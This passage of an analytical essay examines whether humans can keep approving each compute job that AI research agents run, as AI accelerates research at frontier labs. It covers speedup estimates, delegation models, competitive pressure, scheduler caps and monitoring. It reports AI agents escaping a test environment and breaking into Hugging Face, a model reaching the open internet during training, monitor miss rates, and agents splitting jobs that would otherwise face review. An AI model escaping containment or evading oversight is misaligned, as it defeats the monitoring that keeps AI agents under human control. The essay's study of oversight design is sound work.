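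How much of the acceleration comes from AI is also uncertain. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. Tadepalli had earlier tested METR's result against public data and found it convincing, but in late November he argued that growth in research compute reduces AI's share to less than half. If the total speedup is 2× and these shares apply to the extra speed, AI alone accounts for about 1.8× on METR's estimate and less than 1.5× on Tadepalli's.

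Staff estimates have moved much further than benchmark scores. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and because faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast. Still, Cotra notes that 12× is close to the roughly 10× she derived from the doubling of progress, so it would be odd to dismiss the staff estimate completely.

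The last column of the table applies each estimate to the researcher who spends ten minutes a day on approvals, assuming the number of jobs rises by the same factor.

| Estimate | What it measures | Factor | Approval per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Serial labour acceleration | 1.55× | 16 minutes |
| Anthropic, March poll | Output, as staff report it | 4× | 40 minutes |
| Kwa | Researcher's effective output | Over 2× | Over 20 minutes |
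| METR | Pace of AI progress | 2× (1.3× to 3×) | 20 minutes (13 to 30) |
| The Indian Express, autumn polls | Productivity, as staff report it | 12× | 2 hours |

Only the autumn poll results pass the one-hour mark, so approval of each job would probably still be possible for the average researcher today, though irritating, if reviewers answered quickly.

Slow approval would already limit the speedup. If a company with no approval step and a research cycle of 24 working hours added a 15-hour wait to each cycle, its speedup could not exceed 1.6×, even if AI reduced the work time to zero. That is below METR's estimate for Anthropic, which weakly suggests that most of Anthropic's agents don't wait overnight for permission at every step. They may still need permission for each job, because staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers rather than working alone, and a researcher at her desk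 can approve a job in seconds.

METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months, but said its understanding had changed several times and it wasn't confident. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR considered human approval as one.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, compared with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, where the doubling is plausibly due to AI. According to Rodriguez, the company put the acceleration at less than 2× in an August risk report. Mowshowitz recalls an estimate of at least 1.5× in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7×, and METR attributes its own higher figure to the unreleased models it included.

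On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), bases this on expected future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on current models. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card covers a single model and the filing covers where the research is heading. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, that AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

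A company that expects its research to keep speeding up should plan its approval rules for the faster pace, because hiring and training reviewers takes months.

### Scenarios with much larger speedups

Rodriguez writes that if the acceleration kept growing, two years of progress would take six months, then three months, then six weeks. These are speedups of 4×, 8× and about 17×. If the number of jobs grew in proportion, a researcher would spend 40 minutes a day approving them, then 80 minutes, then almost three hours.

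Delay would be the more serious obstacle. With a three-hour wait per 24 hours of work, a company could reach an overall speedup of 8× only if its agents did the work 64 times as fast, and 17× would be impossible. To go that fast, the company would have to shorten the wait or stop requiring approval at every step.

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop, has the pace of AI research doubling in early 2027. If METR is right, Anthropic reached that speedup a few months earlier. In the scenario's darker ending, AI is superintelligent by the end of 2027, so less than a year passes between a speedup at which people can still approve small jobs and one at which they almost certainly can't. The scenario is a story, but it shows how little time a company might have to build a replacement for approving each job.

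Forethought's thought experiment assumes 900 times as much labour. If the number of jobs rose in proportion to the 2- to 20-fold speedup that its interviewees guessed, approval would take between 20 minutes and 3 hours and 20 minutes a day for each original researcher. If the number of jobs rose in proportion to labour, approval would take 150 hours a day for each original researcher. But if each job used 1% of the cluster for a day, the cluster could still start no more than 100 jobs a day, and the same seven reviewers could read them.

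### The range for small jobs and the answer for large ones

For small jobs, with five-minute reviews and a three-hour wait, per-job approval stops working at a research speedup between about 2.7× and 4.5×. If jobs grow in proportion to labour, the limit is about 2.7×, because six times the labour brings an hour of approvals a day and, in Greenblatt's formula, makes research about 2.7 times as fast. If jobs grow only in proportion to research speed, the limit is about 4.5×, because agents already spend half of every cycle waiting at that point, although reviews take less than an hour a day until 6×.

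By this estimate, Anthropic is close to the lower end, since a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies a research speedup of about 2.5×. METR's uncertainty range is wide enough that the company could be well short of the limit or past it.

With one-minute reviews and 20-minute waits, the speedup at which approval of each job stops working would rise to between about 6.5× and 30×, though a minute is hardly enough to notice anything that isn't in the agent's description. If a company relied on reviewers who worked only office hours, its agents would already spend half of each cycle waiting at a speedup of 1.3×.

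No research speedup would force a company to stop reviewing each large job. The size of the cluster limits how many can run, reviewing one costs a fraction of a percent of what its compute costs, and a few hours' delay matters little to a run that takes a day or a week. Even with enough reviewers, a company could still decide to drop the approval requirement, for instance because its agents had become better judges of experiments than its staff.

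## Why companies and their teams gain from larger agent budgets

Most groups inside an AI company have some reason to want agents to ask for approval less often. Their reasons differ, and the public evidence is stronger for some groups than for others.

### Researchers and team leads

Waiting for approval delays the results researchers want. The median OpenAI researcher would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the best coding agents, but an agent that keeps stopping to ask permission is presumably worth less. Promotions probably also depend on good results, but this is a guess because AI companies don't publish how they assess researchers.

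Asking a colleague for approval can also make a researcher feel indebted. One employee quoted by Anthropic said work used to run on small favours that each created a little debt, but Claude's help creates none. If other researchers feel the same way, they will dislike having to ask for approval even when it comes quickly.

Researchers don't want speed regardless of the consequences, though. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, more than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement calling for an international effort to develop tools for managing the pace of AI development. An employee could sincerely support that effort and still find a 20-minute wait for a six-minute test annoying.

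A team lead who leaves part of her compute allocation unused may get a smaller one next time. This is an inference from how most large organisations budget, and no AI company is known to have described such a rule. There is better evidence that others want the chips. OpenAI concluded from its August restrictions that compute under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". At Google, AI researchers sometimes have to queue for computing resources, according to Bloomberg's *Companies Push Employees to Use AI*. Agents with a discretionary budget can use a team's share overnight, when nobody is there to approve jobs.

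At some companies that rewarded staff for using AI, use became a goal in itself. Amazon closed an internal leaderboard of AI use because some employees were running pointless tasks to climb it, Bloomberg reports. At Meta, which had a similar ranking, employees reportedly left agents running for hours to use up tokens, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month*. A team lead anxious to use up her allocation has the same reason not to look too closely at what her agents run.

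### Executives and investors

Executives have publicly promised to automate more of their research. OpenAI announced in autumn 2025 that it would have an automated research intern by September 2026, and says it met that goal. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. It would be odd for OpenAI to announce such a system if a person still had to approve each six-minute test. OpenAI says the researcher will work under human supervision, but a person could provide that by approving only goals and budgets.

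Anthropic put between 6% and 12% of its computing resources into safety monitoring, depending on the type of research, according to Ghaffary. A company can expand this monitoring by assigning more chips to it, without hiring reviewers, so executives probably prefer it to human approval of each job.

The evidence on investors is thinnest. Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have spent enormous sums and will eventually want a return. Idle chips earn nothing, so investors presumably favour keeping them busy. Chips can also earn money by serving customers, though, and Bloomberg links the queues at Google to the commercial success that has made its computing so valuable. An investor who wants revenue soon might prefer smaller budgets for research agents, so investor pressure to keep chips busy doesn't necessarily favour unsupervised research.

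### How a reviewer loses control without giving up the right to decide

A company can keep its approval rule and still lose most of the control the rule was meant to provide. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They argue that real authority depends on who knows more.

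In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike until somebody studies them. The best project for the company is worth *B*. With probability *E*, the superior studies the projects successfully and picks the best one. With probability *e*, the subordinate learns what the projects are worth and proposes his own favourite, which is worth *α* × *B* to the company on average. The closer *α* is to 1, the better his interests match the company's. If the superior has learned nothing, she accepts his proposal, because anything she picked herself would probably be worse.

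Leaving aside the cost of her effort, the company can expect

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*

if she has the final say. If he has it, she can still make a suggestion when he has learned nothing, and the company can expect

*e* × *α* × *B* + (1 − *e*) × *E* × *B*

Subtracting the second from the first gives the value of keeping her right to decide, provided that neither of them changes how hard they work:

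*E* × *e* × (1 − *α*) × *B*

The reviewer's right to decide matters only when she and the agent are both informed and they disagree. If the best project is worth $1,000 and *e* and *α* are both 0.9, a reviewer who understands 80% of the requests adds $72 per project. One who understands 5% adds $4.50, less than a fifth of the $25 that a review costs.

Aghion and Tirole then extend their model to a superior with several subordinates. The more subordinates she already studies, the more effort it takes to study another. If her total attention stays the same, a reviewer who understands 80% of the requests from five agents would understand only 5% of the requests from 80 agents. She still approves every job, but the agents now have nearly all the real authority. This can happen even when she is alert and careful, because it is sensible to accept a better-informed proposal.

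Urgency has a similar effect. In another version of the model, the superior can delay a project while she studies it, but its result will be useful only for a limited time. If we ignore interest, she should start studying it only if

*h* × (1 − *α*) × *T* > *α*

Here *h* is the hourly rate at which she finds the answer, and *T* is the number of hours for which the result will be useful. If she needs five minutes on average to find it, *h* is 12. With *α* at 0.9, she should approve a job unread if its result will be useful for less than 45 minutes. If better agents raise *α* to 0.99, that limit rises to more than eight hours.

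The superior can also let the subordinate start without permission and stop the project later, at some loss. In the model, she intervenes only when the loss from letting it continue is substantial. A discretionary budget works much like this if somebody watches the jobs and can cancel them.

In the model, delegation helps mainly because a subordinate whom nobody can overrule works harder to find good projects. AI agents aren't known to search less thoroughly when a person might refuse their jobs, so the case for delegating to them has to rest on saving the reviewer's time and avoiding delay. The argument about effort applies better to the researcher in charge of the agents, who may stop suggesting unusual experiments if someone keeps rejecting them.

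Aghion and Tirole also assume that the subordinate's interests are of a familiar kind, such as perks, career prospects or an easier life, and that the superior knows how well they match the company's. Nobody has measured *α* for research agents across all the jobs they might submit. For a few jobs the value could be far below zero, and then accepting proposals unread is no longer safe. Aghion and Tirole mention that the possibility of very bad decisions can be a reason to keep formal authority. They also show that a superior who knows nothing else can insist on proof that a proposal isn't of the harmful kind. A reviewer could do this by requiring network settings that she or a program can verify, since an agent's assurance that the job is harmless would not be enough.

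### Which questions should reach a person

Real authority may shift to agents by accident, but a company can also decide in advance which questions agents should bring to a person. Luis Garicano (2000) modelled this choice in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*. In his model, learning to solve a problem is expensive, so ordinary workers learn to solve only the common ones and pass the rare ones to a specialist. Each question takes up the specialist's time, even if she can't answer it. The company must therefore weigh the cost of teaching its workers more against the cost of having them ask more questions.

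The table applies this idea to 100 jobs, using assumed numbers. The last column gives the expected loss if the agent decides alone when a person could have decided better.

| What comes up | Jobs out of 100 | Expected loss per job |
|---|---|---|
| The code crashes | 60 | $1 |
| The agent must choose a setting | 25 | $10 |
| A result looks strange | 10 | $40 |
| The agent wants a much larger run | 4 | $400 |
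| The job touches another team's data | 1 | $5,000 |

If each question to a reviewer costs $25, the agent should ask only about strange results, larger runs and other teams' data, which make up 15 of every 100 jobs. A reviewer who can answer 96 questions a day can then cover 640 jobs a day, rather than 96 if she had to approve each one.

If agents wait an average of 15 hours for an answer, the delay costs $330, as estimated earlier, which brings the total cost of a question to $355. The agents should then ask about only five jobs in 100. If the reviewer can answer in one minute with no wait, a question costs $5 and the agents should ask about 40 jobs in 100. She can answer 480 questions a day, which covers 1,200 jobs. Making questions cheaper therefore gives people more say over the research, although they still approve fewer than half the jobs.

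PMG, an American media agency, lets its staff spend up to $50 a day on AI. Those who hit the limit more than once may get a larger budget or advice on using other models. Digiday quotes a PMG director as calling this a "human in the loop moment". A person therefore gets involved only in exceptional cases, though an expensive request is not always dangerous.

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's *Knowledge-Based Hierarchies* surveys later research on such models and reports that the few empirical studies so far confirm that organisational choices matter. Those studies concern firms staffed by people, where training a hundred workers to handle a rare problem costs about a hundred times as much as training one, so it makes sense to have a few specialists. Once an AI developer has trained a model to handle the problem, every copy can do so. The dividing line may therefore move up much faster than with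 human staff.

In Garicano's model, workers also know when they don't know something, and they have no reason to hide it. An agent can be confidently wrong about a job that touches another team's data, and then it won't ask anyone. The main advantage of per-job approval over letting agents decide when to ask is that it doesn't depend on the agent recognising an exception.

### Competition as a two-by-two game

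A company must also consider its rivals' choices. Suppose two equally strong companies, A and B, both require approval of small jobs. If only one drops the requirement, its faster research brings in $300 million a year at its rival's expense. If both drop it, neither gains on the other. Either way, a company that drops approval can expect incidents to cost it $100 million a year. The table gives each company's yearly gain or loss in millions of dollars.

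| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | A 0, B 0 | A −300, B +200 |
| **A drops approval** | A +200, B −300 | A −100, B −100 |

If B keeps approval, A gains $200 million by dropping it. If B drops approval, A loses $300 million by keeping it but only $100 million by dropping it too. A therefore does better by dropping approval whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both companies drop approval and lose $100 million each, although they would have lost nothing if both had kept it.

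The result holds only if a lead is worth more than the expected cost of incidents. If incidents cost $400 million a year, each company does best to keep approval, whatever its rival does. Only the costs a company bears itself affect this choice, so A's best reply stays the same even if its incidents also cost B or the public $500 million.

How much of a lead a company gains by dropping approval depends on the size of its jobs. Approval adds little delay to large runs, so dropping it would bring almost no lead, and even a small risk of incidents makes keeping it the best reply to competitors. The incentive to drop approval is stronger for small jobs, but the gain shrinks if a shortage of compute limits the company's research.

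A shared rule requiring human approval, with fines for breaking it, would make dropping approval more expensive for every company. If inspectors caught half of the companies that broke the rule, the expected penalty would be half the fine. In the table, a company gains $200 million by breaking the rule, so the fine would have to exceed $400 million to make breaking it unprofitable.

Without fines, each company could threaten to drop approval if the other did. This deters cheating only if it is discovered quickly. A company that cheats unnoticed for three months gains $50 million, then loses it within six months once its rival also drops approval. If the cheating went unnoticed for two years, the rival's retaliation would take four years to cancel the gain. The threat also fails if a brief lead gives a company a permanent advantage.

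It is difficult to verify that a company requires human approval of each job, because a change in the rule is almost invisible from outside. Discussing pauses in development, Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that companies would have an enormous incentive to defect quietly. A company that stopped requiring approval would be even harder to catch than one that broke a pause, because it would still be running the same kinds of jobs on the same cluster. Inspectors would need access to the scheduler's logs. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own employees. If every major company did this, the evaluators could probably verify an approval rule, provided their agreements covered it.

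### Pause commitments and the calls for a slower pace

Companies have said much more about pausing development than about approving jobs. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This fits the game well, since a company that paused for a while would lose its place only if a rival were close behind.

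In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought a pause by one company would accomplish much less, mainly changing which company was in front. These statements suggest that Anthropic would more readily keep a safety measure that slows it down if its rivals had to keep it too.

In September 2026, several AI company leaders publicly favoured slower development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman also urged a slower pace, but he and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace themselves. President Trump rejected new rules. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed. Pachocki also wanted companies'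 own safety frameworks to be mandatory and enforced from outside.

It's hard to tell how much these calls prove. A company gives up little by asking for rules that would bind everyone, and if it is in a prisoner's dilemma, it has good reason to ask. But OpenAI had already paused some training after a serious incident, apparently without waiting for its rivals. Either the company cares about more than its competitive position, or it had concluded from the incident that continuing would do it more harm than good.

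Pachocki also thought the need to build defences was the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. On that view, a lead is valuable for safety as well as profit, so people who worry about AI risk can end up wanting faster research with fewer interruptions at their own company.

Pausing training is a much bigger sacrifice than approving each job. A company that refuses to pause while its competitors continue might still accept a 20-minute wait before each run. Competitive pressure against pausing is therefore indirect evidence of pressure against job approval, and it applies best to small jobs, where the waits add up.

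### Whether budgets come down again

Outside the AI developers, budgets for AI use fell in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, reported in June that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' use after encouraging it for a year. Uber had already spent its annual budget for Claude Code. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, mentions high costs elsewhere, including one employee who spent more than $150,000 in a month and an Nvidia executive whose research team cost more in AI use than in pay.

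SemiAnalysis spoke to more than 50 corporate customers and found that most now have AI budgets, according to IBTimes UK. In October, *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) described a leaked Accenture memo under which the company pays a basic amount for each person and charges the rest to project budgets, with authorisation.

| Company | Limit per person | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
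| Accenture | $29 a month, more with authorisation | Waterschoot |
| Uber | $1,500 a month for each of certain coding tools | Bloomberg |
| Workday and Stripe | About $2,000 a month | IBTimes UK |
| Apple | $200 a day for engineers | Digiday |

Accenture denies setting a firm limit on access to AI tools and says the $29 figure was an example of one part of its funding approach.

These limits cover employees' use of AI tools, not research agents on a developer's own cluster, where spending is far higher. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, twelve times Apple's daily limit for engineers. Uber pays an outside supplier for every token, while OpenAI runs its own models and pays less than list price. An AI developer that has already paid for its chips also gains little cash by cutting its agents' budgets, unless it can use the freed chips to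 serve customers.

The cuts do show that companies can reverse a budget increase. When the bill became too high, these companies lowered people's spending limits. They aren't reported to have started approving each request, so a company can shrink a discretionary budget without bringing back per-job approval.

Some companies that limit AI use also loosen the limits when needed. Roast, a marketing agency, has capped its staff's tokens since March but gives individuals more at busy times, according to Digiday. Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, argues that companies should not ration AI at all, because they can recover from overspending in the next quarter but not from being left behind. AI developers have even more reason to think this way, because they compete by doing research faster.

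Agents with a fixed budget in dollars can also do more if prices fall. If the cost of a small experiment halves, an agent with $1,000 a day can run twice as many without asking. According to Digiday's article, though, AI may never be this cheap again, in which case a fixed budget would buy less. A company that wants to limit how many jobs run without review would therefore have to cap their number as well as agents' spending.

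## Budgets, quotas and automated checks that replace approval of each job

A company that stops approving each job still has to limit what its agents can spend and what they can do. Spending is easier to limit because cluster schedulers already enforce several kinds of cap. The table shows the most one agent could spend under four of these caps, at the March 2026 rental price of $2.35 per chip-hour. The cap settings are assumptions.

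| Cap | Setting | Most in a day | Most in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per job | $200 | No limit | No limit |
| Per project | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Standing quota | $1,000 a day | $1,000 | $365,000 |
| Simultaneous use | 64 chips | $3,610 | $1.3 million |

### A cap on each job

A cap on each job protects the company from a runaway job, such as a training run that hangs on Friday evening and would otherwise hold its chips until Monday. Administrators of the Slurm scheduler can set a maximum number of chips and a maximum running time, and Slurm ends any job that overruns. The cap doesn't limit total spending, though, because the agent can submit another job as soon as the last one ends. A thousand jobs of $200, each within the cap, cost $200,000.

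Autoresearch, a small program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, uses a cap of this kind. An agent edits the training script of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one chip, and keeps the change if the model's score improves. Fortune (2026) describes the three parts of this setup as one file the agent may change, one objective measure to improve, and a fixed time limit for each experiment. The code that calculates the score is in a separate file, which the agent is not supposed to edit.

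In one overnight run, the agent completed 126 experiments, according to VentureBeat. Their 10.5 hours of training would have cost about $25 at the rental price, about the same as one five-minute review. Reviewing all 126 would have cost $3,150.

The five-minute limit would have let the agent continue for a month. The bill stays small because the agent has only one chip, which costs $56 a day. A company that gave 1,000 agents one chip each under the same rule would spend $56,000 a day.

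### A cap on each project

A project cap does limit the total. Slurm can track the chip time an account has used and, once the account reaches its limit, kill its running jobs and start no new ones. This can be wasteful. Suppose an agent has 1,000 chip-hours left and submits a confirmation run that needs 64 chips for 24 hours, or 1,536 chip-hours. Slurm kills the run after less than 16 hours, wasting up to $2,350. An optional Slurm setting prevents this by starting a job only if the account has enough chip time left to finish it.

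A second setting can make a project cap much looser. By default, Slurm gradually reduces its record of past use, halving it every seven days, because it also uses that record to decide whose turn is next. With a cap of 8,000 chip-hours, an agent at its limit regains about 5,500 chip-hours a week (8,000 × ln 2), so it could use almost 300,000 over a year. An administrator who wants a fixed total has to turn this reduction off.

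An agent can stay within a correct project cap and still divide the money badly. It could spend the whole budget on the first day or the first idea, and the scheduler would detect nothing unusual.

### Standing quotas and caps on simultaneous use

A standing quota limits how fast an agent spends. Slurm can reset its usage records every day, week or month, so the quota renews automatically. This is convenient, but it means that nobody has to decide again whether the work is still worth the money, and an agent on a forgotten project can keep spending $1,000 a day.

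The total also depends on who holds the quota. If every agent and subagent gets $1,000 a day, an agent that starts ten subagents raises the total daily limit to $11,000. A single quota for the whole team or research goal avoids this. The company must also decide what happens to unspent money. If it expires at midnight, the agent has a reason to spend the rest before then. If it accumulates, an agent that has been idle for a month can spend $30,000 in a day.

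A cap on simultaneous use limits how much hardware an agent can occupy at once. Quotas in Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, work this way. Kubernetes adds up what a team's workloads have reserved and rejects any request that would exceed the team's limit, but it doesn't count past use. The company should count chips rather than jobs, since ten jobs could occupy ten chips or ten thousand.

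This cap is most useful when something goes wrong outside office hours. If an agent capped at 64 chips starts running useless jobs at 6 p.m. and someone stops it at 9 a.m., the company loses at most about $2,300. But an agent that uses all 64 chips around the clock spends $1.3 million a year without exceeding the cap.

A sensible company would combine these caps. If an agent is allowed to spend up to $200 per job and $1,000 a day on at most 64 chips, and its quota expires after 30 days, it can spend at most $30,000 before a person has to renew the quota.

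### Knight Capital and limits on the total

Stock markets have already replaced human approval of each transaction with automated limits, because computers began sending orders far faster than anyone could read them. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with access to an exchange to check orders automatically before sending them. The checks must reject orders that look like mistakes, for instance because of their price or size, and block any that would exceed preset credit or capital limits.

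On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders to the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC found that Knight had assigned a $2 million limit to the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

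A budget for research agents would fail in the same way if it only produced a warning, so the scheduler has to refuse the next job automatically. The precedent is weaker for harm that doesn't show up as spending, such as deleting someone's data, because a scheduler can't measure how close an agent is to causing it the way a broker can measure its exposure in dollars at any moment.

### Low-priority jobs that others can interrupt

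A company can also let agents run any job on otherwise idle chips. In Slurm and Kubernetes, a higher-priority job can displace a lower-priority one. Slurm can cancel the displaced job, suspend it or return it to the queue.

These jobs take almost nothing away from other research, so there's little point in reviewing them for waste. They suit quick tests better than long runs, though. If interruptions come at random, on average every *m* hours, a job that needs *t* uninterrupted hours takes on average

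*m* × (e^(*t* ÷ *m*) − 1)

hours of running time. With an interruption every ten hours, a six-minute test is hardly affected, but a 24-hour run that has to start again each time needs about 100 hours. If the run saves its progress every hour, it needs only about 25.

The agent may also wait a long time for idle chips. OpenAI's teams quickly found other uses for the compute that its August restrictions freed, and a cluster that busy may have few idle chips. An agent can also do as much damage on idle chips as on reserved ones.

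### Human approval above a size limit

People can still approve large jobs, which stay few no matter how many agents there are. Slurm administrators can run their own script on each job request as it arrives, and the script can hold any job above a certain size until a person releases it.

An agent can avoid the limit by splitting its work into smaller jobs. A confirmation run in the duplicates project costs $3,610, above the $250 at which a review pays for itself. If the agent saves its progress and continues in a new job each time, it can split the run into 15 jobs of about $241. It may do this without intending to evade review, because small jobs start sooner.

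The company can close this gap by limiting the project's total spending as well as the spending on each job. The duplicates project used about $17,900 worth of compute, so if a person had to approve every further $1,000, it would need 17 approvals in two weeks instead of 240. Each time, the reviewer could read the results so far and decide whether the project should continue, which is probably easier than judging whether a single job makes sense.

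### Random inspection afterwards

Inspecting a random sample of finished jobs causes no delay, but it can't prevent problems. It does measure common ones well. If people inspect 600 of 60,000 jobs and find that 10% were useless, the true share is very likely between about 7.5% and 12.5%.

Inspecting a random sample of jobs is also fairly good at catching mistakes that an agent repeats. If people inspect 1% of jobs, a mistake that an agent makes in 100 jobs has a 63% chance of appearing in the sample at least once, compared with 1% for a mistake it makes in only one job.

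Rare harm is much harder to rule out. Suppose people inspect 600 of 60,000 jobs a day for 30 days, and none of the 18,000 they inspect is harmful. Even if they recognise harm whenever they see it, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most about 1 job in 6,000 is harmful, which allows up to about ten harmful jobs a day.

The sampling rate can be much lower than 1%. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that, as of July, Anthropic reviewed some internal traffic only by randomly sampling 0.2% of it. At that rate, an agent would have to repeat a mistake about 350 times for the company to have a 50% chance of seeing it at least once. The article also reports that outside reviewers found gaps in Anthropic's monitoring coverage.

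### What Anthropic's automated checks catch

Automated checks can cover every action rather than only a sample. Anthropic's figures for August 2026 are the most detailed that any company has published. On the company's most-used internal platform, a monitor checks every agent action before it runs. It blocked about 1 in 47,000 decisions that month, or roughly 21,000 in total and almost 700 a day.

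The second system reads transcripts of the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, according to Mint. The 50 or so cases that reach people are therefore about 1 in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the second system flags one or two of every 1,000 transcripts. If that rate and the weekly total describe the same transcripts, the system reads 50 to 100 million a week, and a person sees one in every 1 to 2 million. A billion decisions a month is about 226 million a week, so each transcript would contain only two to five decisions, which seems too few for agents that work for hours. The second system may split long sessions into short transcripts, or it may also read work not counted in the billion decisions.

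Few enough cases reach a person that each can be examined properly. At two hours per case, 50 cases a week are full-time work for two or three people. Spending five minutes on every flagged transcript would take 208 full-time reviewers. Spending five minutes on every blocked decision would take only about eleven, so Anthropic could have a person read them all. The published figures don't show whether anyone does.

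They also don't show how many problems the monitor missed. The table gives three possibilities that all fit a billion decisions with 21,000 blocked.

| Harmful decisions by agents | Fewest the monitor missed | Fewest false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 16,000 |
| 21,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 79,000 | 0 |

A low rate of blocking could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor is too lenient. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists the three variables that Anthropic uses to assess its oversight: coverage, latency and the rate of escalation. They measure how much the system checks, how quickly it does so and how often it passes a case on, but not how accurate it is.

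The automated check in Claude Code missed 17% of unauthorised actions in a small test. If the internal monitor missed the same share, and every block was correct, about 4,400 harmful decisions went through in August. This is only a rough illustration, because the two systems may perform quite differently and many of the blocked actions were surely harmless.

Planting fake dangerous actions would give better evidence, as it would for human reviewers. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators, who could run such tests. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says they will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures like these.

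Incident reports also reveal some of what automated checks miss. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that OpenAI plans to publish regular accounts of unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour and began with six. Such accounts give a minimum number of incidents, since a company can only report those it eventually noticed.

### Checks that lead to a person

Some harm develops over many steps that each look innocent. Mint reports that Anthropic designed its monitoring to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that emerges gradually across several agents. A reviewer who approved single jobs would also have trouble spotting such gradual harm, especially if each agent's jobs went to a different person.

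OpenAI's system first uses software to look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Other models then examine the model's reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent can read the whole transcript and decide whether to alert a person.

In September 2026, a model in training reached the open internet through a misconfigured network service. OpenAI's system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later, while training was still under way. In 18 minutes, an agent limited to 64 chips can waste about $45 of compute, but it can also copy or delete a great deal of data. A quick response therefore limits spending much more than it limits damage.

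OpenAI also replayed its records of an incident in July, when its agents escaped a test environment and later broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. With the new safeguards, the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had expanded the system in response to that incident, so the replay was an easier test than an unfamiliar incident would be.

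These systems check for dangerous or unauthorised behaviour, but they aren't designed to stop an agent from spending its whole budget on a pointless experiment. A company that relies on them for safety therefore still depends on the agent's judgement about what to run.

### How agents spend a budget of their own

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a budget and let them decide how to use it. They took the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public and asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 to answer each in a paper good enough for a leading conference. One question was whether software can break a language model's personality into separate, adjustable traits. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data has lost accuracy because its data changed.

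Each agent had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 for model use, and separate credit for renting chips. It could check its spending and remaining time at any time. The original papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

The agents needed no help with the research engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one agent repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. But the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

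The agent working on personality traits spent just over a third of its $3,000 and the other spent about 40%, although their instructions encouraged them to use what remained. One declared its work complete hours before the deadline, just after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again.

The agents had also abandoned promising ideas on thin evidence. The first planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. The second considered six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours, after small experiments that couldn't have settled the question. It then wrote a paper arguing that the approach didn't work. The researchers had found the initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early attempts.

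Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol. This time the agent used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out different ideas, and by the time it began testing one at a larger scale, it had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper.

### Why these results argue against large budgets now

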